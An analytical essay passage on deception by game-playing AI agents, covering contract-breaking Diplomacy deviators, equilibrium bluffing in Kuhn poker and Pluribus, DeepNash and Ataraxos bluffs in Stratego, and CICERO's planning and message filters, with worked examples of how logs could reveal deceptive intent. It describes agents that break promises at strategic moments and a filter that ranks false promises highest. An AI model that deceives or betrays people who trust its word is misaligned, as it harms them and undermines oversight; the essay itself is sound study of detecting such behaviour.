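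*AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) describes Simple Deviators as agents that "forget" they agreed to a contract. Deleting the contract from such an agent's memory before it chose its orders would not change its choice. An observer reading the log would find a broken commitment but no intention to break it.

The two deviators may give identical orders, but only the Conditional Deviator's log can show that the agent was exploiting its partner's compliance. When the agent has promised peace but finds that an attack has a higher value than any peaceful order, the log records both values and the prediction that the partner will keep the peace. An observer can then rerun the choice with the partner free to attack. If the agent now prefers a peaceful order, it originally chose to attack because it expected the partner to keep the deal.

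That does not show that the agent made the promise in order to deceive. Both players submit their orders at the same time, so the promise, rather than the attack, must have misled the partner. The agent made that promise based on a calculation in which it kept its word. Under the intent-based definition in the previous section, the Conditional Deviator exploits a false belief that it did not set out to create.

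The agent's policy as a whole could still exploit false beliefs in the way the previous section described, which is a good reason not to trust it. However, Kramár and colleagues chose to combine honest negotiation with a willingness to break deals, because they wanted to study broken promises. The agent never compared this combination with an honest policy.

### Punishment and the late betrayal

The other players can defend themselves without settling any of this. Kramár and colleagues gave two types of agent a response to broken contracts. Binary Negotiators stop making deals with the offender for the rest of the game. Sanctioning Agents keep negotiating with others but start choosing orders that hurt the offender, by subtracting the offender's chance of winning from their own and picking the order with the highest result. For example, they would prefer a 25 per cent chance of winning that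 leaves the offender with 5 per cent to a 30 per cent chance that leaves the offender with 20.

Binary Negotiators and Sanctioning Agents both detect a betrayal by comparing the partner's orders with the contract. They would therefore punish a Simple Deviator, which ignores the deal, just as they punish a Conditional Deviator, which calculates the gain from breaking it. Against Conditional Deviators, Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the advantage of breaking contracts, and Sanctioning Agents, when in the majority, won more often than the deviators. This defence needs no access to anyone's planner, but it starts only after the first betrayal.

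Kramár and colleagues then built a Learned Deviator to get around the punishment. It behaves like a Baseline Negotiator until a turn when the immediate gain from breaking a contract is above one threshold and a measure of the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. From then on, it acts as a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tried different pairs of thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents, with more than 40,000 games for each pair.

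With the best thresholds, the Learned Deviator kept 99.8 per cent of its peace contracts and won only 1.7 per cent more often than the Sanctioning Agents. It broke contracts on turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns. It won 53.1 per cent of the games in which it broke a contract, partly because it chose moments when the others were in a poor position to respond. The results for contracts on exact orders were similar.

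Like some human Diplomacy players, the Learned Deviator can keep its promises for a long time and then break one at a crucial moment. Kramár and colleagues call the resemblance striking, and suggest that the game may simply reward this behaviour. Before the thresholds are met, the agent chooses its orders just as an honest agent would, and nothing in its calculations connects an early promise with a later betrayal. An observer might conclude that it had spent 80 turns building trust for a final betrayal, but its log would contain no evidence of such a plan. The search for good thresholds, which took place before the game, did favour patience.

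Even so, an observer with access to the agent could often predict a betrayal before the agent signs the contract. The thresholds are fixed, and the policy and value networks are available during negotiation, so the observer could use them to estimate whether the agent would break the contract. The estimate would be uncertain because the simulations involve random sampling and other players may make further deals. The agent does not run this check when it makes a promise, although it has everything it needs to do so.

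### What a promise adds to the value of betrayal

The Conditional Deviator assumes that a partner who signs a contract will keep it. An agent that negotiates with people, such as CICERO, has to predict how much a conversation will change what they do. Researchers can therefore ask how much a promise adds to the value of a betrayal.

Suppose an agent can either keep a deal or betray its partner. Keeping the deal is worth 5 to the agent whatever the partner does. Betrayal is worth 8 if the partner complies with the deal and 3 if not. The agent's planner predicts that the partner will comply 20 per cent of the time if the agent promises nothing, and 90 per cent of the time if it promises to keep the deal.

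| | Predicted compliance | Value of betrayal | Value of keeping the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the promise | 20% | 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.0 | 5 |
| With the promise | 90% | 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5 | 5 |

Betrayal is the better choice only if the partner complies more than 40 per cent of the time. The agent would therefore keep the deal if it had not made the promise, and betray the partner if it had. If an observer reruns the choice of move with compliance set back to 20 per cent, the agent switches from betrayal to keeping the deal, which shows that betrayal is the better choice only because of the promise.

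It does not show that the agent made the promise for that purpose. The agent may have planned to keep its word, perhaps to earn the partner's trust for later turns, and changed its plan only when it compared its moves after the conversation and found that betrayal was worth 7.5. This would be opportunistic betrayal. In a planned betrayal, the agent makes the promise because it expects the promise to make betrayal more profitable. Both agents would predict 90 per cent compliance, calculate the same two values and play the same move, so a reader could not distinguish them using a log that started after the promise.

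The comparison that led the agent to make the promise would show whether the betrayal was planned or opportunistic. In a planned betrayal, the agent would have paired the promise with the move that breaks it, and in an opportunistic one, with the move that keeps the deal. In the planned case, promising and then betraying would be valued at 7.5. The best option without a promise would be to keep the deal, worth 5, so the promise would add 2.5. If the observer set compliance to 90 per cent with or without the promise, betrayal would be worth 7.5 either way and the promise would add nothing.

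To show that an agent made a promise because it expected to gain from breaking it, the log has to include the value of promising, the value of not promising, and the moves and predicted replies behind both numbers. A record of the planned move alone would not be enough. An agent that accepted every deal by a fixed rule might already be planning to break one when it agreed to it, so its promise would be insincere but not motivated by the expected gain. The deviators built by Kramár and colleagues never compare the value of promising with the value of not promising. Even on the turn when a Conditional Deviator breaks a contract, its log entry for the promise would look like an honest agent's.

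## What do value estimates show when an agent bluffs?

A log can show that an agent preferred a deceptive move if that move has a higher value than the honest alternative. In poker, the two values are often equal when the agent plays well. For example, betting and checking with a worthless hand might both be worth −1, in which case an observer can't tell from the values why the agent bet.

### A poker game with three cards

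In 1950, the mathematician Harold Kuhn published a version of poker small enough to solve by hand. The deck has a King, a Queen and a Jack. Two players each put 1 into the pot and take one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player checks or bets 1. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player can check or bet 1, and if there is a bet, the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. A player wins or loses 2 if someone calls a bet, and 1 otherwise.

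The second player has only one equilibrium policy. With the King, they always bet or call. With the Queen, they check when they can and call a bet one time in three. With the Jack, they fold to a bet, but after a check they bluff one time in three.

The first player has a range of equilibrium policies. They can bet the Jack with any probability from 0 to 1/3, but must bet the King three times as often. They always check the Queen, and if the second player then bets, they call with a probability equal to their probability of betting the Jack plus 1/3. For example, a player who bets 20 per cent of Jacks also bets 60 per cent of Kings and calls with about 53 per cent of Queens.

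The Jack can't win a showdown, so a first player who bets with it is bluffing. The opponent is equally likely to hold the Queen or the King. If the first player checks, an opponent with the Queen also checks and wins the showdown, while an opponent with the King bets and the first player folds. The first player loses 1 in both cases, so checking is worth −1.

If the first player bets with the Jack, an opponent holding the King calls, and the first player loses 2. An opponent holding the Queen folds two times in three, so the first player wins 1, and calls one time in three, so the first player loses 2. The bet is therefore worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2) = 0 against the Queen. Averaged over both opposing cards, it is worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × (−2) = −1, the same as checking.

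The same method gives the other values.

| First player's card | Value of checking | Value of betting |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | −1/3 | −1/2 |
| King | 7/6 | 7/6 |

A first player who bets with the King wins an average of 4/3 against an opponent with the Queen, who sometimes calls, and 1 against an opponent with the Jack, who always folds, for an overall average of 7/6. Using the better value for each card, the first player expects (−1 − 1/3 + 7/6) / 3 = −1/18 a hand, which matches the published solution. The two actions differ in value only when the first player has the Queen.

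### Why the bluff and the check must tie

If q is the probability that the second player calls with a Queen, betting the Jack is worth 1/2 × [(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−2)] + 1/2 × (−2), which simplifies to −1/2 − 3q/2. Checking is worth −1, so the first player should bluff with every Jack if q is 0, when the bluff is worth −1/2, and never bluff if q is 1, when it is worth −2. The two actions are worth the same only when q is 1/3. At equilibrium, a player mixes two actions only if they are worth the same, because otherwise the player could gain by always choosing the better one.

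The first player's betting rates likewise make an opponent holding the Queen indifferent between calling and folding. Since the first player bets Kings three times as often as Jacks, a bet comes from a Jack one time in four. Calling is worth 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × (−2) = −1, and folding is also worth −1. The proportion of bluffs therefore depends on the opponent's values, so an observer who has only the bluffer's values can't explain it.

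An equilibrium player at the lowest probability in the range, 0, never opens with a bluff and also checks every King, while another bluffs with a third of their Jacks. Their value tables are identical and both lose 1/18 a hand on average, so you can tell only from their policies which of them bluffs.

This is a problem for the second section's test of intent, which is whether the agent would still prefer the deceptive move if the opponent's reply were fixed. In Kuhn's game, checking the Jack is already as good as betting it, so the agent has no preference to test.

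### Showing the opponent the card

An observer can test what the bluff depends on by rerunning the game with the first player's card visible to the opponent. An opponent holding a Queen then calls every bet made with a Jack and folds to every bet made with a King.

| Action | Value with the card hidden | Value with the card visible | Reply that changes the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack checks | −1 | −1 | None |
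| Jack bets | −1 | −2 | The Queen stops folding |
| King checks | 7/6 | 1 | The Jack stops bluffing |
| King bets | 7/6 | 1 | The Queen stops calling |

The bluff's value falls by 1 point because the opponent now always calls it with the Queen. The opponent holds the Queen half the time and used to fold it to the bluff two times in three. Each fold that becomes a call leaves the first player 3 points worse off, so the loss is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3 = 1. The honest King bet's value falls by 1/2 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/6 because the opponent no longer calls it with the Queen, which used to give the first player an extra point.

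A fall in value is not enough to identify a bluff. The value of an honest bet with a King falls too, because strong hands also benefit from secrecy when opponents call them by mistake. The observer therefore has to identify the false belief behind each reply. A bluff with a Jack profits when an opponent holding a Queen folds, as they would if they had seen a King. An honest bet with a King profits when that opponent calls, as they would if they had seen a Jack.

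Comparing each bet with its alternative separates the bluff with the Jack from the bet with the King more clearly. When the opponent can see the card, betting the Jack is worth 1 less than checking it, while betting and checking the King are still equal, so only the bluff becomes an error. However, this comparison misses slow play. A player who checks a King profits when an opponent with a Jack mistakes it for a weak hand and bluffs, but checking the King is still no worse than betting it when the opponent can see the card. The observer therefore also needs to know the opponent's replies that produce the values.

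### How poker programs learn to bluff

Poker programs usually find equilibrium policies with counterfactual regret minimisation. Brown and Sandholm (2019) report that every competitive program for Texas hold'em had used some version of it for at least six years. A program using this method starts by playing at random against copies of itself. It then reviews each decision and calculates how much more or less it would have earned from each available action. It adds each difference to a running total for that action, called the action's regret, and chooses actions with higher regrets more often in later rounds.

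A program can learn to bluff this way in two rounds of Kuhn's game. Suppose both players first choose each option half the time and update their policies together. For the first player, betting the Jack is worth −0.5, because the opponent folds half the time. Checking is worth −1.25, partly because the first player sometimes calls a bet with the Jack. The average is −0.875, so betting gets a regret of +0.375 and checking gets −0.375. Under a common rule, players choose actions in proportion to their positive regrets, so the first player bets every Jack in the second round.

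By then, the opponent has also learned to call with Queens and Kings. The bet now loses 2, while checking and folding would lose 1. The regret for checking rises by 1 to 0.625, and the regret for betting stays at 0.375, so in the third round the first player bets with a Jack 37.5 per cent of the time. In two-player poker, the average policy over many rounds approaches an equilibrium.

The training updates make the agent bluff more often when opponents fold too often, and less often when they call. These updates are better evidence of why the agent bluffs than the tied values at the end of training. Seeing them requires a training log, because the final totals don't record which folds and calls produced them. The final policy also plays the same way whether or not the opponent still folds.

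### Every hand at once

Pluribus, a program by Brown and Sandholm, plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Its basic policy took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, at an estimated cost of $144. Pluribus follows this policy in the first of the four betting rounds and usually searches for a better one after that. Over 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, it won an average of 48 big blinds (a big blind is a forced bet at the start of a hand) per thousand hands, with a standard error of 25. With six players, the method no longer guarantees an equilibrium, but the results suggest a very strong policy.

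Pluribus tracks how likely it would have been to reach the current situation with each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands in Texas hold'em. Its search calculates how it would act with all of them, and only then does it look up the action for its real hand.

Anyone who stored this calculation could see what Pluribus would have done with a different hand without dealing it one. A bluff would appear as a weak hand with some probability of raising, listed with the strong hands that also raise. The probabilities for the different hands are also close to what an opponent who knew the policy would believe before considering their own cards. Pluribus therefore computes something like an opponent's belief about its cards, which the representationalists in the second section would want to find.

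Pluribus's predictions of its opponents' replies contain less evidence of deception. Beyond a certain depth, the search lets each player choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand: the basic policy, or one that leans towards folding, calling or raising. If Pluribus played in an unbalanced way, its opponents in the search could switch to the option that exploited it. Pluribus also doesn't adapt to the habits of particular opponents, so its log would not contain a prediction that a certain professional will misread a bet.

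Carnegie Mellon University publicised Pluribus with a video in which the program "makes a massive bluff against pro players". In BBC News' *Pluribus*, Noam Brown, one of its builders, calls bluffing "mathematical behaviour" and says that the program doesn't view it as deceptive and that "it's just the way to make the most money". Brown gives a different explanation in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, saying that the program aims to be unpredictable because opponents would fold if it bet only good hands. Facebook, which helped to build Pluribus, adds that a player who always bluffed would be too predictable and would probably lose a lot of money.

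Brown's second explanation fits Kuhn's game better. Betting the Jack earns no more than checking it. The bluff helps when the player holds the King. If the first player bet every King but no Jacks, an opponent with the Queen would learn to fold to every bet. Betting the King would then be worth 1 instead of 7/6, the same as if the player had shown the card. An observer who looked only at the values for the Jack would miss this reason for bluffing.

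### Bluffs in Stratego, without search

DeepNash, which plays Stratego without searching, also learned to bluff. DeepMind (2022) described it in the announcement as going "far beyond game tree search altogether".

Perolat and colleagues describe three bluffs from DeepNash's online games against people. In Stratego, the stronger of two fighting pieces usually wins, but the Spy can capture the 10, the strongest piece, by attacking it. In one game, DeepNash chased an 8 with an unidentified Scout, which is a 2, as though the Scout were the 10. The opponent led the Scout towards a Spy, attacked with the Spy and lost it. In another game, DeepNash moved its real 10, and the opponent apparently took it for something weaker and lost an 8 attacking it. In the third, DeepNash brought a Scout close to the opponent's 10 as if the Scout were a Spy, which helped DeepNash capture a 5 a few moves later.

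Perolat and colleagues say that words such as "bluffing" describe how a human observer might naturally interpret this behaviour. Guinness reports in *Here’s how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* that they also think the words might refer to mental states DeepNash can't have. The descriptions of what opponents believed are also interpretations, based on those opponents' moves.

A value estimate from another game shows that DeepNash can account for the benefit of secrecy. DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8, but its opponent had not identified any of its remaining pieces, while the opponent's 10, 9, an 8 and two 7s had been revealed. DeepNash valued the position at 0.403, or about a 70 per cent chance of winning, and went on to win. The estimate covers the whole position, so it can't show how much any one secret was worth.

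The policy raises a similar problem. In another position, DeepNash could have captured a 6 with its 9, but it gave that move no probability. Perolat and colleagues suggest it probably valued keeping the 9 hidden more than winning a piece. Their explanation is a guess, since the policy shows only that DeepNash rejected the capture.

A counterfactual query could test such explanations. An observer could change DeepNash's input so that the Scout that chased the 8 is already revealed to the opponent, then run the network again. If the probability of the chase fell sharply, the original choice depended on the Scout being hidden. The observer could also replace the Scout with a 10 to see whether DeepNash chases the 8 in the same way when the threat is real. Both situations occur in normal Stratego games, so the network should handle them better than an artificial position.

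It may be too late to run this test. When Sokota and colleagues offered to arrange a match between DeepNash and their own program, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. Sokota and colleagues also point out that DeepNash's online opponents were far from the top level and didn't know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. Its successful bluffs are therefore limited evidence of how well it could mislead strong players.

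### What search adds

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) first reported the program Ataraxos in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. In Barrage, a faster version of Stratego that rewards more risk and bluffing, its network won 50-game series without search against three of the four top-ranked players. Ataraxos's bluffs may therefore come from the network and not from the search.

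In its match against Pim Niemeijer, Ataraxos used 1,000 simulations for each search, looking 40 moves ahead. The same network plays both sides in these simulations, but for each move it uses only the information available to the player whose turn it is. A simulated opponent that retreats from an unidentified Scout therefore doesn't know what the piece is. With a complete log, an observer could see how often the opponent retreated and what that was worth to Ataraxos, then mark the Scout as identified and compare the opponent's replies.

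The simulated opponent is a copy of Ataraxos, so the action values approximate the results of self-play, whoever the actual opponent is. A retreat predicted in a log is what Ataraxos would do in the opponent's place, which may not be what it would predict for a particular human. This is a weaker form of prediction than the chess bots' models of human mistakes, but it still depends on what the opponent can see.

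The values also don't determine the move by themselves. Ataraxos makes a limited change to its original policy and picks a move at random from the updated probabilities. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty for straying too far from the original policy, the program's rating fell from 2218 to 1733, well below the 2095 that the network achieved without search. They explain that the search overfitted to quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share. An observer would need the original policy as well as the values to explain why Ataraxos bluffed.

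Ataraxos also receives an estimate of what its opponent could know. Twelve of its input grids give the probability, from the opponent's point of view, that each of Ataraxos's pieces is a given type. The program calculates these probabilities as though both players had arranged and moved their pieces at random. They can reflect that a piece that has moved isn't a Bomb, but not that a Scout has been behaving like a 10. Other inputs record which pieces have threatened or avoided others, so the network might learn how the chase looks to an opponent. An observer would need to study the network's activations to find out whether it does.

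Human players noticed that Ataraxos used some bluffs less often than people do and used others that people consider too risky. They found its pieces hard to identify from their movements and felt that opponents did "as it wants". These are impressions from watching and playing against it. Sokota and colleagues have made the code and the records of the Niemeijer games public, and they put the cost of training at under $8,000. Outside researchers could therefore try the queries described here. Brown and Sandholm withheld the full code of Pluribus because people play poker for money, but released pseudocode for its main components.

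### Is a bluff deception or just good play?

Bluffing can be mathematics, as Brown describes it, and still be deceptive. A payoff can explain why an agent chooses an action without explaining how the action earns the payoff. A fraudster may care only about money but still gets it by misleading people. In Kuhn's game, betting with the Jack makes money only when an opponent holding the Queen folds, and that opponent would call if they could see the Jack.

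A better argument for treating an equilibrium bluff as ordinary play is that the opponent can know the policy completely, including how often the first player bluffs. An opponent who holds a Queen and faces a bet correctly puts the chance that the first player has a Jack at one in four, and loses no more on average by folding than by calling. Both players also know that the rules allow bluffing. On this view, folding is a reasonable response to uncertainty, and the opponent's probabilities are accurate over many hands.

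But those probabilities are accurate only when averaged over both Jacks and Kings, so a single bluff can still mislead an opponent who knows the policy. Before the bet, an opponent holding a Queen thinks the bettor is equally likely to have a Jack or a King. After the bet, the opponent raises the probability of a King from 1/2 to 3/4, even if the card is a Jack. The weak signaller in the war game could not mislead an informed target in this way, because weak and strong signallers both always defended.

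This makes the bluff deceptive in its effect, but deceptive intent also requires that the agent chose it for that effect. At equilibrium, the agent's value estimates for bluffing and checking are equal. The policy shows how often the agent bluffs and what a bet should lead an informed opponent to believe. The counterfactual query shows that the bet's value depends on the opponent not seeing the card. None of this evidence shows that the agent preferred to mislead, because it had no preference between betting and checking.

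The evidence is stronger when an agent exploits an opponent's mistakes. Suppose the agent predicts that an opponent holding a Queen will call only one bet in five. Betting the Jack is now worth −1/2 − 3/2 × 1/5 = −0.8, while checking is still worth −1, so the agent bets every Jack. If the observer makes the card visible to the opponent, the value of betting falls to −2 and the agent checks.

The observer can also test whether the agent bets to make an opponent with the Queen fold. Suppose that opponent gave up the pot 80 per cent of the time even after a check. Checking the Jack would then earn 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 against a Queen and still lose 1 against a King. Checking would be worth −0.2 on average, so the agent would check. The agent was therefore betting to make the opponent fold the Queen, which the opponent does only because it can't see the Jack.

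## How does CICERO choose its moves and its messages?

The Diplomacy deviators in the third section made their deals through formal contracts. CICERO has to make its deals in English with people who may not believe it, so its planner has to predict moves from messages, and its dialogue model has to write messages based on the planned moves.

Bakhtin and colleagues entered CICERO in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022. Each negotiation period lasted five minutes, and nobody told the other players that a program was taking part. CICERO sent 5,277 messages and averaged a score of 25.8 per cent, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports two dozen later games against people, in which CICERO also consistently outplayed its opponents.

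*CICERO* (2022), Meta AI's announcement of the system, divides its work into four steps: CICERO predicts what everyone will do, refines the predictions by planning and forms an intent, writes several candidate messages, and filters them. An intent is the set of orders the planner has picked for CICERO and for the player it is talking to. It can include an attack on Norway, but not a reason for mentioning or hiding the attack.

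### Predicting six other players

CICERO first predicts the orders each player will submit, using a network that imitates people. Bakhtin and colleagues trained the network on games from the website webDiplomacy, whose collection included 40,408 games with conversations. The network bases its predictions on the board, the recent orders and the messages CICERO has sent and received. These predictions form the anchor policy.

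Each player has far too many possible sets of orders for the planner to evaluate them all, so it evaluates only 35 per player. It draws 30 candidates from the anchor policy, takes 30 more from a network that was trained through self-play and doesn't take dialogue as input, and keeps the 35 that are most likely under the anchor policy. This step may remove an unusual betrayal, in which case the planner never computes a value for it.

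A network trained only to imitate human players can be misled by false messages. In one position, the imitation network predicted with 94 per cent probability that England would send an army to Norway. Russia then wrote "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!", although England had agreed to nothing, and the network changed its prediction to Belgium, with 85 per cent probability. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the network learned to treat such thanks as proof of an agreement because people rarely send them without one.

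CICERO corrects for this with an algorithm called piKL. *Modeling Strong and Human-like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* had already shown, in chess and Go, that a search which stays close to an imitation of human play predicts strong players' moves better than imitation alone. piKL assumes that each player wants a high value but doesn't stray far from the anchor policy. For a player with policy π and anchor policy τ, it maximises

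u(π) − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the expected value of policy π against the other players' predicted policies. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π departs from τ and is zero when the two are identical. The anchor strength λ sets how heavily departures from τ are penalized.

The algorithm works in rounds. In round t, it takes Q(a), the average value of action a against the policies it has predicted so far, and forms a provisional policy that gives each action a probability proportional to

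τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

The new prediction is a running average equal to (t − 1)/t times the old prediction plus 1/t times the provisional policy. When λ is large, the exponential has little effect and the prediction stays near the anchor policy, but when λ is small, piKL predicts the most valuable action almost regardless of what anyone has said.

CICERO can't predict how closely a person will follow the anchor policy, so in each round it draws λ from six values between 0.001 and 0.3. It runs 256 rounds for itself and one other player, then repeats the calculation for each of the remaining five. It keeps these calculations separate because the conversations are private. If CICERO, playing Italy, discusses a move to Venice with Austria, the prediction for France must not depend on that conversation, which France hasn't seen. Within each calculation, the dialogue-free network supplies the other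 five players' orders, and a value network scores the resulting position.

The six separate predictions don't account for agreements among the other players. For example, Germany may have promised to support France into either the Ruhr or Munich. CICERO can't know which, but it should expect the support to match the move. It draws 1,000 combinations of orders from the separate predictions and reweights them so that combinations whose orders fit together count for more. Each weight is the probability that the dialogue-free network gives to the whole combination, divided by the product of the probabilities it gives to each player's orders alone.

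### How little a promise weighs

CICERO then chooses its own orders. For each candidate, it calculates

value + 0.003 × log(probability in CICERO's own anchor policy)

and picks the candidate with the highest total. Suppose CICERO has told Austria that it will stay out of Trieste. After that conversation, the anchor policy makes keeping the promise four times as likely as attacking, and the attack is worth slightly more.

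| | Value | Anchor probability | 0.003 × log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 0.1500 | 80% | −0.00067 | 0.14933 |
| Attack | 0.1542 | 20% | −0.00483 | 0.14937 |

CICERO attacks. The break-even point is an advantage of 0.003 × log 4, or about 0.00416.

The break-even advantage is small on CICERO's value scale, which uses final scores. An outright winner gets 1 and everyone else gets 0. In games without an outright winner, the players share 1 point in proportion to the squares of their supply-centre counts. The average score is therefore 1/7, or 0.143, and the break-even advantage is about 3 per cent of that. This is equivalent to winning one of 240 games outright when all of them would otherwise have scored 0. Even if the anchor policy made keeping the promise 100 times as likely as attacking, an advantage of 0.014 would be enough to reverse the choice.

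According to the supplementary materials, CICERO multiplies the anchor strengths in its predictions by 10 on the first turn, and adjusts them on every turn based on how uncertain the position is. It is unclear from the materials whether these adjustments also change the final 0.003. If the factor of 10 applies there too, the break-even advantage on the first turn is about 0.042, and an opening promise would be much harder to outweigh.

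A conversation can also affect the choice by changing a move's value. If Austria believes the promise and leaves Trieste unguarded, the attack becomes more valuable. An observer could separate the two effects by rerunning the final choice without the 0.003 term, then rerunning the predictions without the promise.

When its possible moves have equal values, CICERO follows the anchor policy. In a public question session, the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, gave the example of a position in which CICERO is certain to lose whatever it does. It then plays as a person might, which can include retaliating against whoever attacked it. Such a move looks like revenge, but the log would show that the moves had equal values and that CICERO was imitating how people play when they are losing.

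CICERO's predictions of other players shift less abruptly than its own choices. Suppose a partner has made the same promise and faces the same two options. If we hold the values fixed and ignore the adjustments to λ, averaging piKL's formula over the six anchor strengths gives the following.

| Gain from attacking | Predicted chance that the partner attacks | CICERO's own choice in that position |
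|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | Keeps the promise |
| 0.0042 | 39% | Attacks |
| 0.05 | 68% | Attacks |

CICERO therefore assigns a lower probability to a promise being kept when the partner would gain more by breaking it. In the paired calculation, it also models itself this way, drawing its own λ from the same six values, because the partner doesn't know what kind of player CICERO is. Meta AI describes this as predicting what other players think the agent's policy will be. In the middle row, the simulated partner would expect CICERO to attack 39 per cent of the time, but CICERO would attack every time.

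CICERO's estimate of which move its partner expects it to make is the closest it comes to estimating another player's belief, and its promises are about those same moves. The gap between the move CICERO has chosen and the move its partner expects could be logged. But the same gap appears when CICERO picks an unexpectedly friendly move, so the gap alone is poor evidence that CICERO aims to mislead.

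### From a plan to a proposal

An intent also includes orders for the partner. CICERO considers orders that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely ones, both in its piKL prediction and according to a second network, which predicts what a person would talk about at that point. It then picks the orders that are best for CICERO. If the partner's most likely orders have a probability of 50 per cent in both predictions, orders with a probability of 5 per cent can qualify. The partner's orders in an intent are therefore a proposal, and an observer who read them as CICERO's forecast would often be wrong.

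The second network fills in the orders for later turns by imitation, without any planning. Bakhtin and colleagues did this to save time and because future positions are uncertain. So when CICERO promises something for next year, the promise is not based on a value estimate.

CICERO recalculates its intent after messages arrive, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest one. In a published example, CICERO is France and has just proposed a truce to England. If England agrees, CICERO predicts an 85 per cent chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and pulls its own fleet back. If England replies that it can't trust France, CICERO predicts about a 90 per cent chance that England will attack, and attacks Edinburgh. If England asks France to vacate Kiel and Holland as well, CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in place, because leaving would expose it too much.

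An observer has to compare each message with the plan CICERO had when it wrote that message. That plan can be difficult to reconstruct because Bakhtin and colleagues ran each conversation on its own machine, and the orders on another, to keep up with the short turns. A conversation's machine interrupted its work only when its own partner wrote, so a message to Turkey could be based on a plan that a message from Russia had already made outdated. The observer would need the timestamped record from the machine that wrote the message.

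Silence is also hard to interpret. A separate network decides whether CICERO writes to a player, using the board and the conversation but not CICERO's plan. Under additional rules, CICERO starts a conversation with everyone in the first two years of the game, and later with players it plans to cooperate with. A player who hears nothing may be the target of an attack or may have no part in the plan.

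### Teaching the dialogue model what messages mean

The dialogue model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, writes messages to fit an intent. It learned to do this from human messages, which did not come labeled with intents. Labeling them with the orders that the two players later submitted would teach the model to lie, because people lie. For example, if someone promised support and then attacked, the model would learn to promise support when planning an attack.

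Bakhtin and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the orders from the conversation, and used its predictions as labels. They first removed turns that looked dishonest, so that the predictions would follow what players had said. They found these turns automatically, using an earlier dialogue model to estimate how likely a player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", given the conversation and the orders. They discarded the 5 per cent of turns with the highest scores and called the rest the "truthful" subset.

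To label a message, the researchers cut the conversation off at that message, so that later changes of plan couldn't affect the label. They then added two invented messages in which both players said they had entered their orders. They tested the effect of each step on 194 messages that they had labelled by hand with the orders mentioned in them.

| Labelling method | Labels containing the right orders |
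|---|---|
| Basic network | 77% |
| Starting from a network trained on Diplomacy dialogue | 87% |
| Adding the invented agreement | 93% |
| Training only on the "truthful" subset | 97% |

The 97 per cent measures how well the labels fit the wording, not how honest the players were. Bakhtin and colleagues removed suspected lies when training the labelling network, but then used it to label every message in the dialogue model's training data. A lie could therefore stay in the data, labelled as if the player had meant it. From liars' messages, CICERO learned to write similar ones when it planned to do what they promised.

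To test whether the dialogue model followed the intents it was given, two Diplomacy experts judged messages it had written in 126 situations. They found 93 per cent consistent with the plan, compared with 83 per cent for a model that was given the board state but no intents. The intents therefore helped, although most messages fitted the plan without them. The experts were among the paper's authors and had chosen situations they found interesting, but they didn't know which model had written each message.

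Simulated games are a weaker test of the value of intents. CICERO scored 32.0 per cent against six agents that imitated people, and 35.5 per cent when the researchers removed the intents and all the filters. Without filters it sent more messages, and the imitation agents cooperated with whoever wrote to them most, almost regardless of the content.

### Catching messages that contradict the plan

CICERO runs each candidate message through several filters before sending it. Sixteen classifiers screen for nonsense, and in the tournament they rejected about half of what the dialogue model wrote. Another filter checks whether the message contradicts CICERO's plan. It uses an imitation network to estimate the probability of the planned orders with and without the message in the conversation, and CICERO discards the message if it lowers that probability by more than 0.005. For example, if CICERO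 plans to attack Trieste, a promise to stay out should fail this test, because people who make that promise attack less often.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested the filter on 1,013 messages from games with an early version of CICERO. Experts had found that 20 of these contradicted the plan. The filter caught 13 of the 20, or 65 per cent, but with so few contradictions the true detection rate could easily be 45 or 80 per cent. It also removed roughly 240 of the other messages, or 24 per cent, so most of the messages it removed were consistent with the plan. An expert who reviewed the filter's effects in five further games described some of the removed messages as "generic waffle".

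The filter checks only CICERO's own orders for the current turn, so a message can misstate CICERO's plans for next year, or what CICERO expects a third player to do, without lowering the probability that the filter measures.

### The filter that scores what a message does

The dialogue model receives CICERO's full plan as input when generating a message to any player, so the message may reveal a planned attack to its victim. Bakhtin and colleagues call this an information leak and built a value filter to reduce it.

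The value filter takes eight candidate messages. It adds each one to the conversation in turn, recalculates the anchor policy, and reruns piKL to predict how the recipient would then play. It then scores the message by the value of CICERO's planned orders against that predicted play. The main article says the filter recalculates the policies of all players, but the supplementary materials describe only the recipient's, and only the recipient would read the message. If the best and worst scores differ by at least 0.007, or by a factor of at least 1.1, the filter drops the three lowest-scoring messages, and CICERO chooses at random from the rest. The researchers set these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15 per cent of the time.

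Suppose CICERO plans to attack Austria. The attack is worth 0.20 if Austria leaves the target unguarded and 0.16 if Austria guards it. Three of the eight candidate messages reveal the attack, three are about Turkey instead, and two contain a promise to stay away.

| Message | Predicted chance that Austria guards the target | Value of the planned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the attack | 90% | 0.164 |
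| Talks about Turkey | 30% | 0.188 |
| Promises to stay away | 10% | 0.196 |

The filter drops the three admissions. It gives the false promises the highest scores, because the score doesn't depend on whether a message is true. CICERO is still unlikely to send a false promise, because the dialogue model writes messages to match the plan and the contradiction filter would probably catch one that didn't. CICERO will most likely send a message about Turkey.

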